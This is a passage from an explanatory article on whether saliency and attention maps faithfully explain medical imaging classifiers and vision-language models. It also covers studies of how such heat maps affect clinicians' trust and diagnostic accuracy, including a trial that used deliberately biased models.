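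Some of that information may be legitimate. The fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall, so an exact outline of the lung can leave it out while a rectangle includes it. The jump from 0.47 to 0.91 fits this explanation, and Sourget and colleagues also suspect that the network used something near the border of the lungs. But fluid can't explain the results of the network trained with the whole rectangle hidden. On test images with the same area missing, it had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia.

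To see whether a person could do the same, the researchers showed 75 X-rays, some full and some masked, to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images with hidden lungs contained 35 instances of the conditions under study, and the resident found two. One of these was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are hidden. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the networks were using clues that mean little to a doctor making a diagnosis.

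The clues also transferred poorly. The table gives AUCs on 22,004 full X-rays from NIH for three of the networks.

| Trained on | Effusion | Pneumonia | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Without the lungs | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Without the rectangle | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The two networks trained on images that didn't show the lungs performed close to chance in most cases. The network trained on full images did better, but still much worse than it had on the Spanish data.

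The same test gave a different result on photographs of the retina. Networks that had to detect glaucoma from images without the optic disc, where doctors look for it, had AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.44. This is roughly what one would expect if the rest of the image contained no strong shortcut.

Sourget and colleagues also enlarged the mask around the disc in the glaucoma photographs but not in the healthy ones. For the network trained only on discs, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. A network can evidently use the size of a mask as a clue, so masks should have the same size and shape for ill and healthy patients.

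### From a suspicious spot to a tested explanation

The checks become more demanding as they go on, so it makes sense to do them in this order:

1. Cover the suspect region and matching control patches, with several fills.
2. Move the region within the image, or transplant it between positive and negative images, in many pairs and in both directions.
3. Retest the network on a whole set of altered images, with the region hidden from all of them, and train a separate network on the region alone.
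4. Test the original network on patients from another site.

The first three checks should give different results for most of the possible explanations.

| Explanation | Covering the region | Transplanting it from ill to healthy patients | Region alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Changes the score | Usually raises the score | Predicts the label |
| Real evidence | Changes the score | Usually raises the score | Predicts the label |
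| Suppressor | Changes the score | No consistent direction | No better than chance |
| Artefact of the map | No more effect than a control patch | No more effect than a control patch | Either |

Covering a region may also have no effect because another region contains the same evidence, as with the two hazy lungs. For instance, Zech's hospital network would probably still recognise an NIH X-ray with its metal token covered, because so many other cells also indicate the hospital.

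A shortcut and real evidence have the same entries in the table, and cutting and pasting can't distinguish them. Someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the region could show the disease. Testing the classifier at a second hospital helps because many shortcuts, such as the first hospital's style of marker, stop working there. But a drop in performance doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut. The classifier A − B, which is sound, would also get worse at a hospital where the shoulder's exposure no longer matched the lung's.

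Good results at a second site don't prove that a network is sound either. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning worked as a cue in both of their datasets, so it may explain part of the performance that remained at the second site. At almost any hospital, patients who get portable X-rays are likely to be sicker. Testing the network on portable X-rays alone removes that clue, because the PORTABLE label then no longer separates the ill from the healthy.

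## Does a map on the lung show that the network is sound?

Users have a reason to investigate a network if its map highlights a shoulder, but they tend to stop investigating if it highlights the diseased part of a lung, because this looks like proof that the network has learned to recognise the disease. That inference works only if faulty networks seldom produce such maps. Suppose 80% of the maps from sound networks look right to a radiologist, but so do 60% of the maps from networks that rely on a shortcut. If a network is equally likely to be of either kind, one good-looking map raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. Ten more good-looking maps may add little evidence, because whatever made the first map highlight the lung probably affected the others too.

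The percentages in this example are invented. To estimate the real ones, researchers need to know how often the map highlights the right spot even though the network hasn't found the disease there.

### Two scores for agreement with an outline

To compare a map with a radiologist's outline, a program usually turns the map into a region first, by keeping everything above a threshold such as half the map's range. It then computes the intersection over union (IoU):

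IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

If the outline covers 10 cells, the map's region covers 20 and they share 6, the IoU is 6 / (10 + 20 − 6) = 0.25. A perfect match scores 1. Extra area lowers the score, so a region that contains the whole lesion but is six times its size scores 1/6.

The pointing game uses only the map's highest point. If that point lies inside the outline, the map scores a hit, and a method's hit rate is the share of images with a hit. A map can therefore score a hit even if most of its colour is outside the outline.

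Saporta and colleagues used both scores in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently outlined the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. In the preprint's figures, Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29.4% below theirs, and the gap was widest for lung lesions, at 65.9%. The maps generally did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a grid whose cells are several centimetres wide.

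The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the highest point on the Grad-CAM map lay on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Saporta and colleagues caution that it's hard to know whether the network or the saliency method causes such misses. When the highest point does lie on the device, it's also hard to know which of the two is responsible.

### A template that never sees the patient

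A hit rate has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. A point placed at random hits with a probability equal to the fraction of the available area inside the outline, perhaps 25% for an enlarged heart and 1% for a small nodule. But disease doesn't occur at random places. The heart, for example, is in nearly the same position on every frontal X-ray, so a dot placed there on every X-ray would hit almost every enlarged heart.

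Suppose a finding is in the lower right lung in 60 of 100 patients. A template that always marks the lower right lung has a hit rate of 60% without using the image. If a network's maps also reach 60%, they may just be marking the usual location. The other 40 patients are more informative because the template misses all of them.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of a typical score comes from position alone. The test used 984 boxes drawn by radiologists around eight findings in the NIH X-rays. Qiu drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with three boxes of the same size: one shifted, one placed at random and one at the centre of the image. For each finding, the map had to score higher than the best of the three. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1, a lenient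 standard.

Qiu excluded enlarged hearts from the count of findings in the last column below because a control box was correct for them every time under one of the overlap measures.

| Map | Correct boxes, average over findings | Best control | Findings on which the map won |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 48% | 37% | 2 of 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 53% | 36% | 4 of 7 |
| PACE | 60% | 32% | 6 of 7 |

A box of the right size in a standard position therefore scores about three quarters as high as CAM. On a second set of X-rays, which Saporta and colleagues had annotated, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8% and its best control averaged 60.6%. The measure used there divides the overlap by the area of the map's own box.

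The test is informative about the maps only if someone can pass it, so Qiu also scored the three radiologists from the 2022 benchmark against displaced copies of their own boxes. The original boxes scored better than the copies on four to seven of the seven or eight findings. The range is wide because the result depends on how the boxes are made and on which group of radiologists serves as the reference. The count was seven of eight when the three radiologists' boxes were tested against those of the other two, but four of eight when the roles were swapped, largely because one group drew smaller outlines than the other.

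The IoU also depends on the map's threshold. At the usual setting of half the map's range, CAM's typical box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's, so its IoU could not exceed 0.17 even if it was perfectly centred. Raising the threshold to 0.7, with the same network and maps, shrank the box to about twice the size of the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.25 rose from 30% to 37%, but the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 7%.

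A method with a low score can still provide real information. Grad-CAM found only 13% of nodules, but in each of three training runs it found every nodule that the control found and 7 to 10 more.

### Better overlap from a less faithful map

Qiu's third map, PACE, directly tests whether good localisation implies faithfulness. It multiplies the classifier's CAM map by a second map from a different network, trained on X-rays without disease labels. The second map marks patches that look unusual compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. It doesn't use the classifier, so it can't explain the classifier's score. On its own, the second map was correct for 50% of boxes on average, slightly more than CAM and slightly less than Grad-CAM.

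Multiplying the two maps gave the best overlap in the table, but also the least faithful map of the three. Qiu tested faithfulness by covering parts of the X-ray and comparing the maps with the changes in the classifier's score. Qiu tuned PACE on the same boxes used to score it, so its lead may be smaller on new data. On the second set of X-rays, it scored higher than one of the other maps and lower than the other. Whether or not PACE is a good method, adding information from outside the classifier moved the colour closer to the disease and further from what the classifier used.

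### Typical and unusual cases

The Russian-language news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) describes a study of four vision-language models, MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, by researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. They checked the models' attention maps against radiologists' annotations in three public datasets and an additional group of patients with collapsed lungs. On typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than simple anatomical templates made from averaged data. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed localisation that depended on the patient's image, but only on unusual cases, where the finding differed clearly from the average picture.

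The two results are consistent. A template is hard to beat when the disease is in its usual place, so typical cases don't show whether a model finds the disease or has only learned where it tends to be. Both kinds of model will score well on a test set of mainly typical cases, and the average score may hide how differently they perform on atypical ones.

The researchers also removed diagnostic information, and localisation got worse. According to The New Indian Express, principal investigator Syed Faizan thinks the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, the map's position is poor evidence that the model based its answer on that area. For example, a model that wrongly diagnosed an enlarged heart could still produce a convincing map on the heart.

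MAIRA-2's maps had the best overlap, but the two radiologists who reviewed 124 cases rated MedGemma's maps higher. The researchers suggest that a radiologist may prefer a broader map that includes the area around an abnormality. Neither news report gives the scores behind these comparisons, so it isn't clear from them how far the maps beat the templates on unusual cases.

### Cancers in dense breasts

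Chance levels matter especially when researchers compare groups of patients. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers on a mammogram because it looks white, as many cancers do. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) asked whether saliency maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts. Jaheen used 1,345 mammogram views with outlined cancers, 632 of them from dense breasts, and trained three types of network to tell malignant from benign lesions. The saliency maps for each view came only from networks that had not been trained on images of that patient.

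Grad-CAM's highest point fell on the cancer, or within 5 mm of it, in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of views of non-dense breasts. Chance hits can't explain the difference, because a random point would hit slightly more often in dense breasts.

Jaheen's second score, the energy lift, compares the strength of the map inside and outside the lesion:

lift = log₂(saliency per pixel in the lesion / saliency per pixel in the rest of the breast)

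If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and contains 4% of the map's total, the ratio is about 2 and the lift is about 1 bit. A uniform map has a lift of 0 for a lesion of any size, so the lift has the same chance level for every patient, unlike the hit rate.

The cancers in dense breasts were also more often calcifications, which are clusters of tiny specks of calcium (58.7% of lesions, compared with 31.8% in other breasts). Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. To account for such differences, Jaheen adjusted for lesion type and size, breast size and several other factors. The table gives the gap between dense and other breasts, where a negative number means worse maps in dense breasts.

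| Method | Hits per 100 cancers, before | After adjustment | Lift in bits, before | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

After correction for multiple tests, only the gap in occlusion's lift remained significant, and it came mostly from one of the three types of network. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, which fitted the data better, all three gaps in lift shrank to about −0.2 bits and none was significant. The right size of adjustment is uncertain because dense tissue may hide masses, so that doctors mainly find calcifications. If it does, the difference in lesion type is partly an effect of density, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect under study.

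Several controls help to show whether the gap comes from the images, the network or the saliency method. A simple filter that marks small bright spots without using a network scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so the cancers there do stand out less. All three saliency methods had larger gaps than the filter, but only occlusion's was significantly larger after correction. When Jaheen replaced the learned weights with random ones, the gap disappeared for Grad-CAM, and also for Integrated Gradients on the one network tested. The unadjusted gap therefore depends on what the networks learned, not only on the images and the saliency method.

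Jaheen then filled in the cancer from the surrounding tissue, measured how much the network's score dropped, and subtracted the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The difference was smaller in dense breasts, which means the networks relied less on the cancers there. They were also less accurate in dense breasts, with an average AUC of 0.755 against 0.820. Some of the poorly placed maps may therefore correctly show that the network used the wrong tissue. A version of ROAD, the test that removes pixels and fills the holes from their neighbours, supports this interpretation. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the pixels marked as most important lowered the score more than removing the least important ones.

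Every view in the study contained a cancer that a radiologist had already found, so the study can't show how the maps behave on cancers that dense tissue hides completely. Those are the cancers a screening programme would most want help finding.

### Attention maps of medical vision-language models

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied vision-language models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They compared the models' attention maps with radiologists' boxes and outlines. To test faithfulness, they covered patches of the image one at a time and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for its answer.

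On a Spanish set of X-rays, the rank correlation between the attention a patch received and the effect of covering it was −0.098 for MedGemma, Google's medical model, and −0.050 and −0.168 for two fine-tuned versions. For Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, it was −0.117. A useful map would have a clearly positive correlation, but here the patches with the most attention were slightly less influential than the others. On a second set, from Vietnam, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The sign depends on the data, but the maps are little help in identifying which patches matter in either set.

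MedGemma's attention was also no stronger on the disease than elsewhere in the Spanish X-rays. The base model's attention had a coverage score of 0.037 for the radiologists' boxes, 0.042 for the same boxes after shifting them, and 0.052 for random boxes far away.

LLaVA-RAD, a model made for chest X-rays, had the only positive correlation on the Spanish set, at 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. Covering patches hardly affected it, so the correlation is between its attention and changes that were almost zero, and doesn't show an advantage over the other models. A program can still draw an attention map for such a model, and a viewer can't tell from the map that the answer came almost entirely from the text of the question.

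Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps as controls, to check that a map could pass the localisation test. Both did better than shuffled maps by a statistically clear margin, but the DenseNet, the classifier with the clearest numbers, had modest scores. Its highest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points more than for shuffled maps, and 20.9% of its colour lay inside the outline. For one MedGemma version, with attention multiplied by its gradient, the highest point fell inside the outline in 39.7% of cases, 17.1 points more than for shuffled maps. The best MedGemma map had 21.4% of its attention inside the outline, slightly more than the DenseNet.

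Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the classifiers pass where the vision-language models fail. Their results support this for raw attention in the base model and for attention rollout, which had a hit rate of 0.3%, but not for every kind of map. They used the classifiers only as controls for localisation and in a test of inserting and deleting pixels. In that test, the DenseNet's map beat a random order by 0.024, and no vision-language model's map differed from a random order by more than that. The study is good evidence against trusting attention maps, but weak evidence that Grad-CAM maps of ordinary classifiers are much better.

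The researchers had no access to the attention weights of one model, CheXagent, so they tested its decisions directly by covering either the radiologist's box or a random region of the same size. On the Vietnamese X-rays, covering the box had a much larger effect than covering the random region, by 0.568 with a grey patch and 0.692 with a blurred one. On the Spanish X-rays, the difference was only 0.038, indistinguishable from zero. The model seems to use the diseased region in one dataset but not in the other, so the result of a check at one hospital may not apply at another.

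Newer methods may narrow the gap. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) presents a method called MedFocus and reports that it substantially outperforms existing ones, though some of its maps still mark the right part of the body without locating the lesion. Highlighting on the shoulder, usually a warning sign, was correct in one of the paper's examples. The question was whether an X-ray showed metal that surgeons had used to fix a bone, and MedGemma's maps concentrated on the left shoulder and collarbone, where the metal was.

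### Shortcuts inside the lung

Even a map that beats every chance control and agrees with the effect of covering patches shows only where the network found its evidence. A shortcut, such as a sign of treatment, can be in the same place as the disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let out the air between the lung and the chest wall. If many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" come from patients who already have a drain, the drain predicts the label.

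A network that had learned only to detect drains would produce maps that highlight the right area, because the drain lies in the space where the air collects. In a Grad-CAM map with cells 5 cm wide, the two would often share a cell. Suppose 80% of the positive X-rays in a test set show a drain. The network would find 80% of the collapsed lungs but miss all the untreated patients, for whom an alert would be most useful. Covering the highlighted region wouldn't reveal the problem, since it would hide the air and the drain together. To reveal it, the developers would have to calculate the network's accuracy separately for patients with and without a drain.

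Image texture is harder to notice because it has no edges and no fixed location. A scanner or a hospital's software can leave a faint grain over the whole film. If most pneumonia cases come from one hospital, as in Zech's data, that hospital's grain predicts pneumonia wherever the network measures it. The network might well measure it in the lungs, where other structures interfere less than they do over the spine or the heart.

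The map would then cover the lungs and look right, because it shows which area mattered but not which property of that area did. To test for such a shortcut, a researcher has to change that property within the same area. For instance, they could smooth away the grain while leaving the visible anatomy intact, or process healthy patients' X-rays with the other hospital's software, and see whether the pneumonia score changes.

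### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

Maps have exposed real shortcuts, such as a classifier's reliance on the source tag on photographs of horses. In most such cases, somebody noticed that the map highlighted an odd part of the image. Researchers have also planted shortcuts themselves to study whether maps can reveal one that the viewer isn't looking for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on images, including X-rays of hands and knees, after adding a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to one class. They made sure that the networks relied on this artificial cue. They then tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, methods that measure a network's use of human concepts, and methods that list the training images that most influenced an answer.

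A user who doesn't know about the cue may have only images without it, so the researchers compared the faulty network's maps for such images with those of a normal network. If the maps look alike, the user has no sign of the fault. They concluded that the methods were ineffective for detecting an unknown cue, especially one that isn't a distinct object, like the blur. They also found that saliency maps could suggest that a network depended on a cue when it did not. A user who investigated every suspicious map would therefore spend time on sound networks and still miss some faulty ones.

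Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used a different kind of planted fault in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a photo classifier to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained one of 12 triggers. The triggers were small patches, changes to the style of the whole picture, and natural objects. The researchers then ran 16 saliency tools on images that contained a trigger. This made the task much easier than a real search, where nobody knows which images to examine, but the tools still often failed to identify the fault. For the style triggers, there is no correct region to highlight, since the whole picture is the trigger.

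Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) report more encouraging results in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They added three types of artificial confounder to chest X-rays and tested five saliency methods and one network, Attri-Net, that produces its own explanations as part of classifying. Attri-Net and SHAP, a method based on the cost-sharing rule that switches inputs on in different orders, did best, and Sun and colleagues concluded that both can reliably identify faulty behaviour. The test covered only confounders that the researchers had added themselves, so they knew what a correct map should show. The result suggests that a good method can confirm a suspicion about a visible artefact, which is an easier task than the one Adebayo and Muelly set.

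### Training a network to have good maps

If poor maps and poor performance at new hospitals had the same cause, a developer could fix both by training the network to use the right region. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They compared several ways of training a network to ignore everything outside the region an expert had marked as relevant in each image. Once trained, the network didn't need the expert's marks to classify new images.

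These training methods improved accuracy on test data that differed from the training data, by an amount that depended on the size of the difference. But the improvement in accuracy didn't closely follow the improvement in the maps, so moving the colour towards the expert's region didn't reliably indicate that a network would do better on new data. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. The scanner's grain would be one such cause, because a network restricted to the lungs can still detect the grain there.

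## Do people judge a network better when they see its heat map?

Even a faithful heat map is of little use if it doesn't help people make better decisions. Studies of viewers measure whether people like an explanation, whether it makes them trust the system more, or whether it improves their decisions. People can like a map and trust the system more without making better decisions.

Suppose a network is right about 80 of 100 X-rays. A doctor who accepts every answer is also right 80 times. To do better, the doctor has to overrule the network, and mostly when it is wrong. If the doctor corrects a share *a* of the 20 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects a share *b* of the 80 right ones, the number of correct diagnoses is

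80 − 80*b* + 20*a*

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and a doctor reviewing its answers corrects a share *a* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *b* of its correct answers. The doctor makes more than 80 correct diagnoses only if *a* is more than four times *b*. With *a* at 50% and *b* at 5%, the doctor makes 86. If reassuring heat maps then make the doctor trust the network more, so that *a* falls to 10% and *b* to 1%, the number drops to about 81. The most important thing to measure is therefore what people do when the network is wrong.

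### Liking and trusting

Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five additions to a program that outlines anatomical structures during pituitary surgery. The saliency map had the lowest mean satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5, and a map of the program's certainty about each outline had the highest, 4.18. When the surgeons ranked the five by preference, the saliency map came second last, and they did not rank it significantly above the plain outlines with no explanation. One surgeon objected that it shows where the program is looking but not whether it is confident.

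The researchers drew all the displays in ordinary graphics software, with invented but plausible colours, so these ratings apply to the idea of a saliency map rather than real output. Some surgeons complained that the saliency map favoured obvious structures over the more dangerous areas between them, but that was because of how the researchers had drawn it. The study didn't test whether any of the displays changed a decision.

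Explanations often increase trust. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

People will even give up accuracy to have an explanation. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with nearly 1,000 participants and four explanation methods, two of which produce heat maps. Participants preferred a model with explanations, and they wanted a model without them to be 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate before they would switch. Giving up that much accuracy makes sense only if the explanations help people catch at least that many errors.

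### A biased model whose map shows the bias

Sarah Jabbour and collaborators tested whether heat maps help clinicians catch errors, in a randomised trial described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

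Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI input | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
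| Sound model with heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model. The confidence interval for this gain runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have had no effect or may have undone more than half of the harm, but they are unlikely to have undone all of it. With the sound model, clinicians who saw maps gained 1.5 points more than those who didn't, which could also be chance.

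This was a favourable test for heat maps because they exposed the fault. One biased model, actually a network trained to predict age, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its map marked the collarbones, chest bones and spine instead of the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Another model was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, and its map highlighted body fat, co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

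In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. The trial suggests that clinicians often fail to draw the right conclusion from a map, even when it contains a plain warning. According to the University of Michigan, Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants also saw only three biased cases each, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A radiologist who saw the same program mark bones week after week might become suspicious.

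### Boxes on a chest X-ray

Another randomised experiment, run in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation for the same advice. In it, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant. The advice was correct for six cases and wrong for two. One kind of explanation put boxes around the important regions of the X-ray, and the other showed a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

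Three radiologists prepared the boxes and comparison images by hand, so the experiment tested the effect of highlighting without the blur and misplaced colour of a computed heat map. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

| Advice | Boxes | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

With correct advice, the boxes' advantage of 7.5 points is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 11 points if the answers are treated as independent. With wrong advice, boxes did 2.5 points worse, but the interval runs from about 11 points worse to 6 points better, so this difference may not be real. The published standard errors for the wrong-advice percentages, about 1 point each, make the difference look more certain than it is. They closely match the result of dividing by all 1,735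 answers in the experiment, whereas dividing by the roughly 200 answers in each group gives standard errors of about 3 points. The difference with wrong advice was also not significant in the researchers' own statistical model, which doesn't rely on the published standard errors.

The rows differ much more than the columns. For an X-ray of a collapsed left lung, 74 of 77 physicians were right when the advice was correct and came with a box. When the advice was a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, also with a box, 4 of 19 were right. The physicians had looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice but had not recorded a diagnosis, so we don't know how many would have been right without it.

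Boxes also made physicians quicker to agree with the advice than comparison images did, whether the advice was correct or wrong. The researchers measured how fast each physician's final diagnosis moved towards or away from the advice, and described quick agreement as "reliance without verification". The physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness and of their own confidence didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

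On these estimates, boxes gain 7.5 points over comparison images when the software is right and lose 2.5 when it is wrong, so they lead to more correct diagnoses as long as the software is right more than about a quarter of the time. The estimates don't show whether boxes are better than no explanation, because every physician saw either boxes or comparison images. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* did include a group with no explanation, giving physicians the same advice with or without marks on the X-ray. The marks helped physicians who were not specialists in the task. All the advice was correct, though, so the study couldn't test whether marks make wrong advice easier or harder to notice.

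### A heat map before the diagnosis

In both of these experiments, people saw the explanation together with the system's answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) presented them one at a time. First, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked at limb X-rays and decided alone whether anything was abnormal. They then saw a Grad-CAM map and decided again, and finally saw the network's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The study deliberately used a poor network, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table shows the participants' average accuracy (%).

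| Examinations | No AI | After the heat map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| Network wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Abnormality present | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |
| No abnormality | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |

The heat map alone brought almost no benefit. When the network was right, all the improvement came after participants saw its diagnosis. On X-rays with an abnormality, participants did significantly worse with the heat map. Their scores fell from 65.9% to 57.6% in the statistical test, which used slightly different averages from the table.

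One possible reason is that a heat map is hard to interpret without the network's prediction. A participant who sees a bright patch on a wrist can't tell whether the network classified the wrist as abnormal. Even a strong colour isn't enough to tell, because rescaling can make weak evidence look strong.

The students were more easily swayed. They reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heat maps, compared with 14.3% for the qualified radiographers. When the network was wrong, seeing its heat map and diagnosis together lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Both groups' trust in AI fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 over the course of the study, which was a reasonable response to this network.

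The experiment had no group that looked at the X-rays again without AI, so some of the changes may come from a second look or from fatigue. Viewing conditions were also poor, with 43% of participants using a mobile phone. The figures therefore indicate the direction of the effects more reliably than their size in a hospital.

### Learning to predict a network

Heat maps have helped people in some laboratory tasks. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use heat maps to learn how a network behaves. Its 1,150 online participants studied example images with the network's answers, some with heat maps and some without. They then had to predict the network's answers for new images without seeing any maps, so that they could not read the answers off the maps.

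The researchers measured a map's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied with it by that of people who had studied without one:

utility = accuracy with maps / accuracy without maps

A utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. As a control, some participants saw a map of where people tend to look, which contains no information about the network.

| Map shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Everyday photographs |
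|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the husky-or-wolf task, the network decided by the background, such as snow or grass, and ignored the animal. Participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted its answers 82% of the time on average over three sessions, compared with 62% for those without maps. In the second task, the network classified leaves by features that non-experts would struggle to find, and the maps helped a little. In the third, the network had misclassified half of the photographs, and no method helped participants understand why.

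Heat maps could convey the network's rule in the task where they helped, because the evidence was in an obvious place, had a simple name, and was used in the same way from one image to the next. Colin and colleagues found that standard tests of faithfulness did not predict when maps would be useful. How complex a map looked and how hard it was to identify what mattered in the highlighted region were better predictors of failure.

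The task may also explain why these participants noticed a bias and Jabbour's clinicians didn't. The participants studied a series of examples from one network solely to work out its rule. The clinicians each saw a few cases and had to diagnose the patient in each one.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People can predict a network's answer without knowing whether it is right. Someone who has learned that the network relies on snow to identify wolves can predict that it will label a husky on snow as a wolf, but will recognise the mistake only if they know what a husky looks like.

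Kim and colleagues directly tested whether people could detect a classifier's errors, using photographs of birds from species that most people can't identify. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a harder task, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation but no species name, and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The explanations therefore contained some useful information, but not enough to rely on.

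These headline figures come from several methods, including two that match parts of the image to training examples, so they don't describe Grad-CAM alone. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the questions asked people to rate vague ideas on too fine a scale, and that the display hid the strength of each match. The objection about the display concerns only the example-based methods. The objection about the scale could also affect the confidence ratings for heat maps, but it applies less to the choice among four predictions, which has a correct answer.

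*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment in which people saw heat maps while helping a network classify photographs. For everyday objects, the maps were no more effective than showing the most similar training images. For dog breeds, teams of a person and a network did worse with the maps than the network did alone. In terms of the earlier formula, these people rejected too many right answers for each wrong one they caught. The maps' scores on automatic tests again predicted the teams' performance poorly.

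### Supplying the missing reason

A common explanation for over-reliance is that viewers supply the reason the map leaves out. A doctor sees the answer "pneumonia" and a bright patch on the lower right lung, looks there for something that could justify the answer, finds a faint shadow, and assumes the network responded to it. The network now seems to agree with the doctor, although the doctor provided the medical argument. This happens just as easily when the answer is wrong, because most patches of an X-ray contain something that could be mistaken for a sign of disease. Kim and colleagues describe people's readiness to believe an explained prediction as confirmation bias.

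People may trust a network more when its explanation agrees with their own reading of an image, but the effect may be small. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer scans, one type of explanation raised radiologists' confidence when it matched what they had seen and lowered it when it exposed an error. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured how much the features clinicians named as reasons for a diagnosis overlapped with those the AI system named. When both had reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between this overlap and the clinicians' trust was only 0.087.

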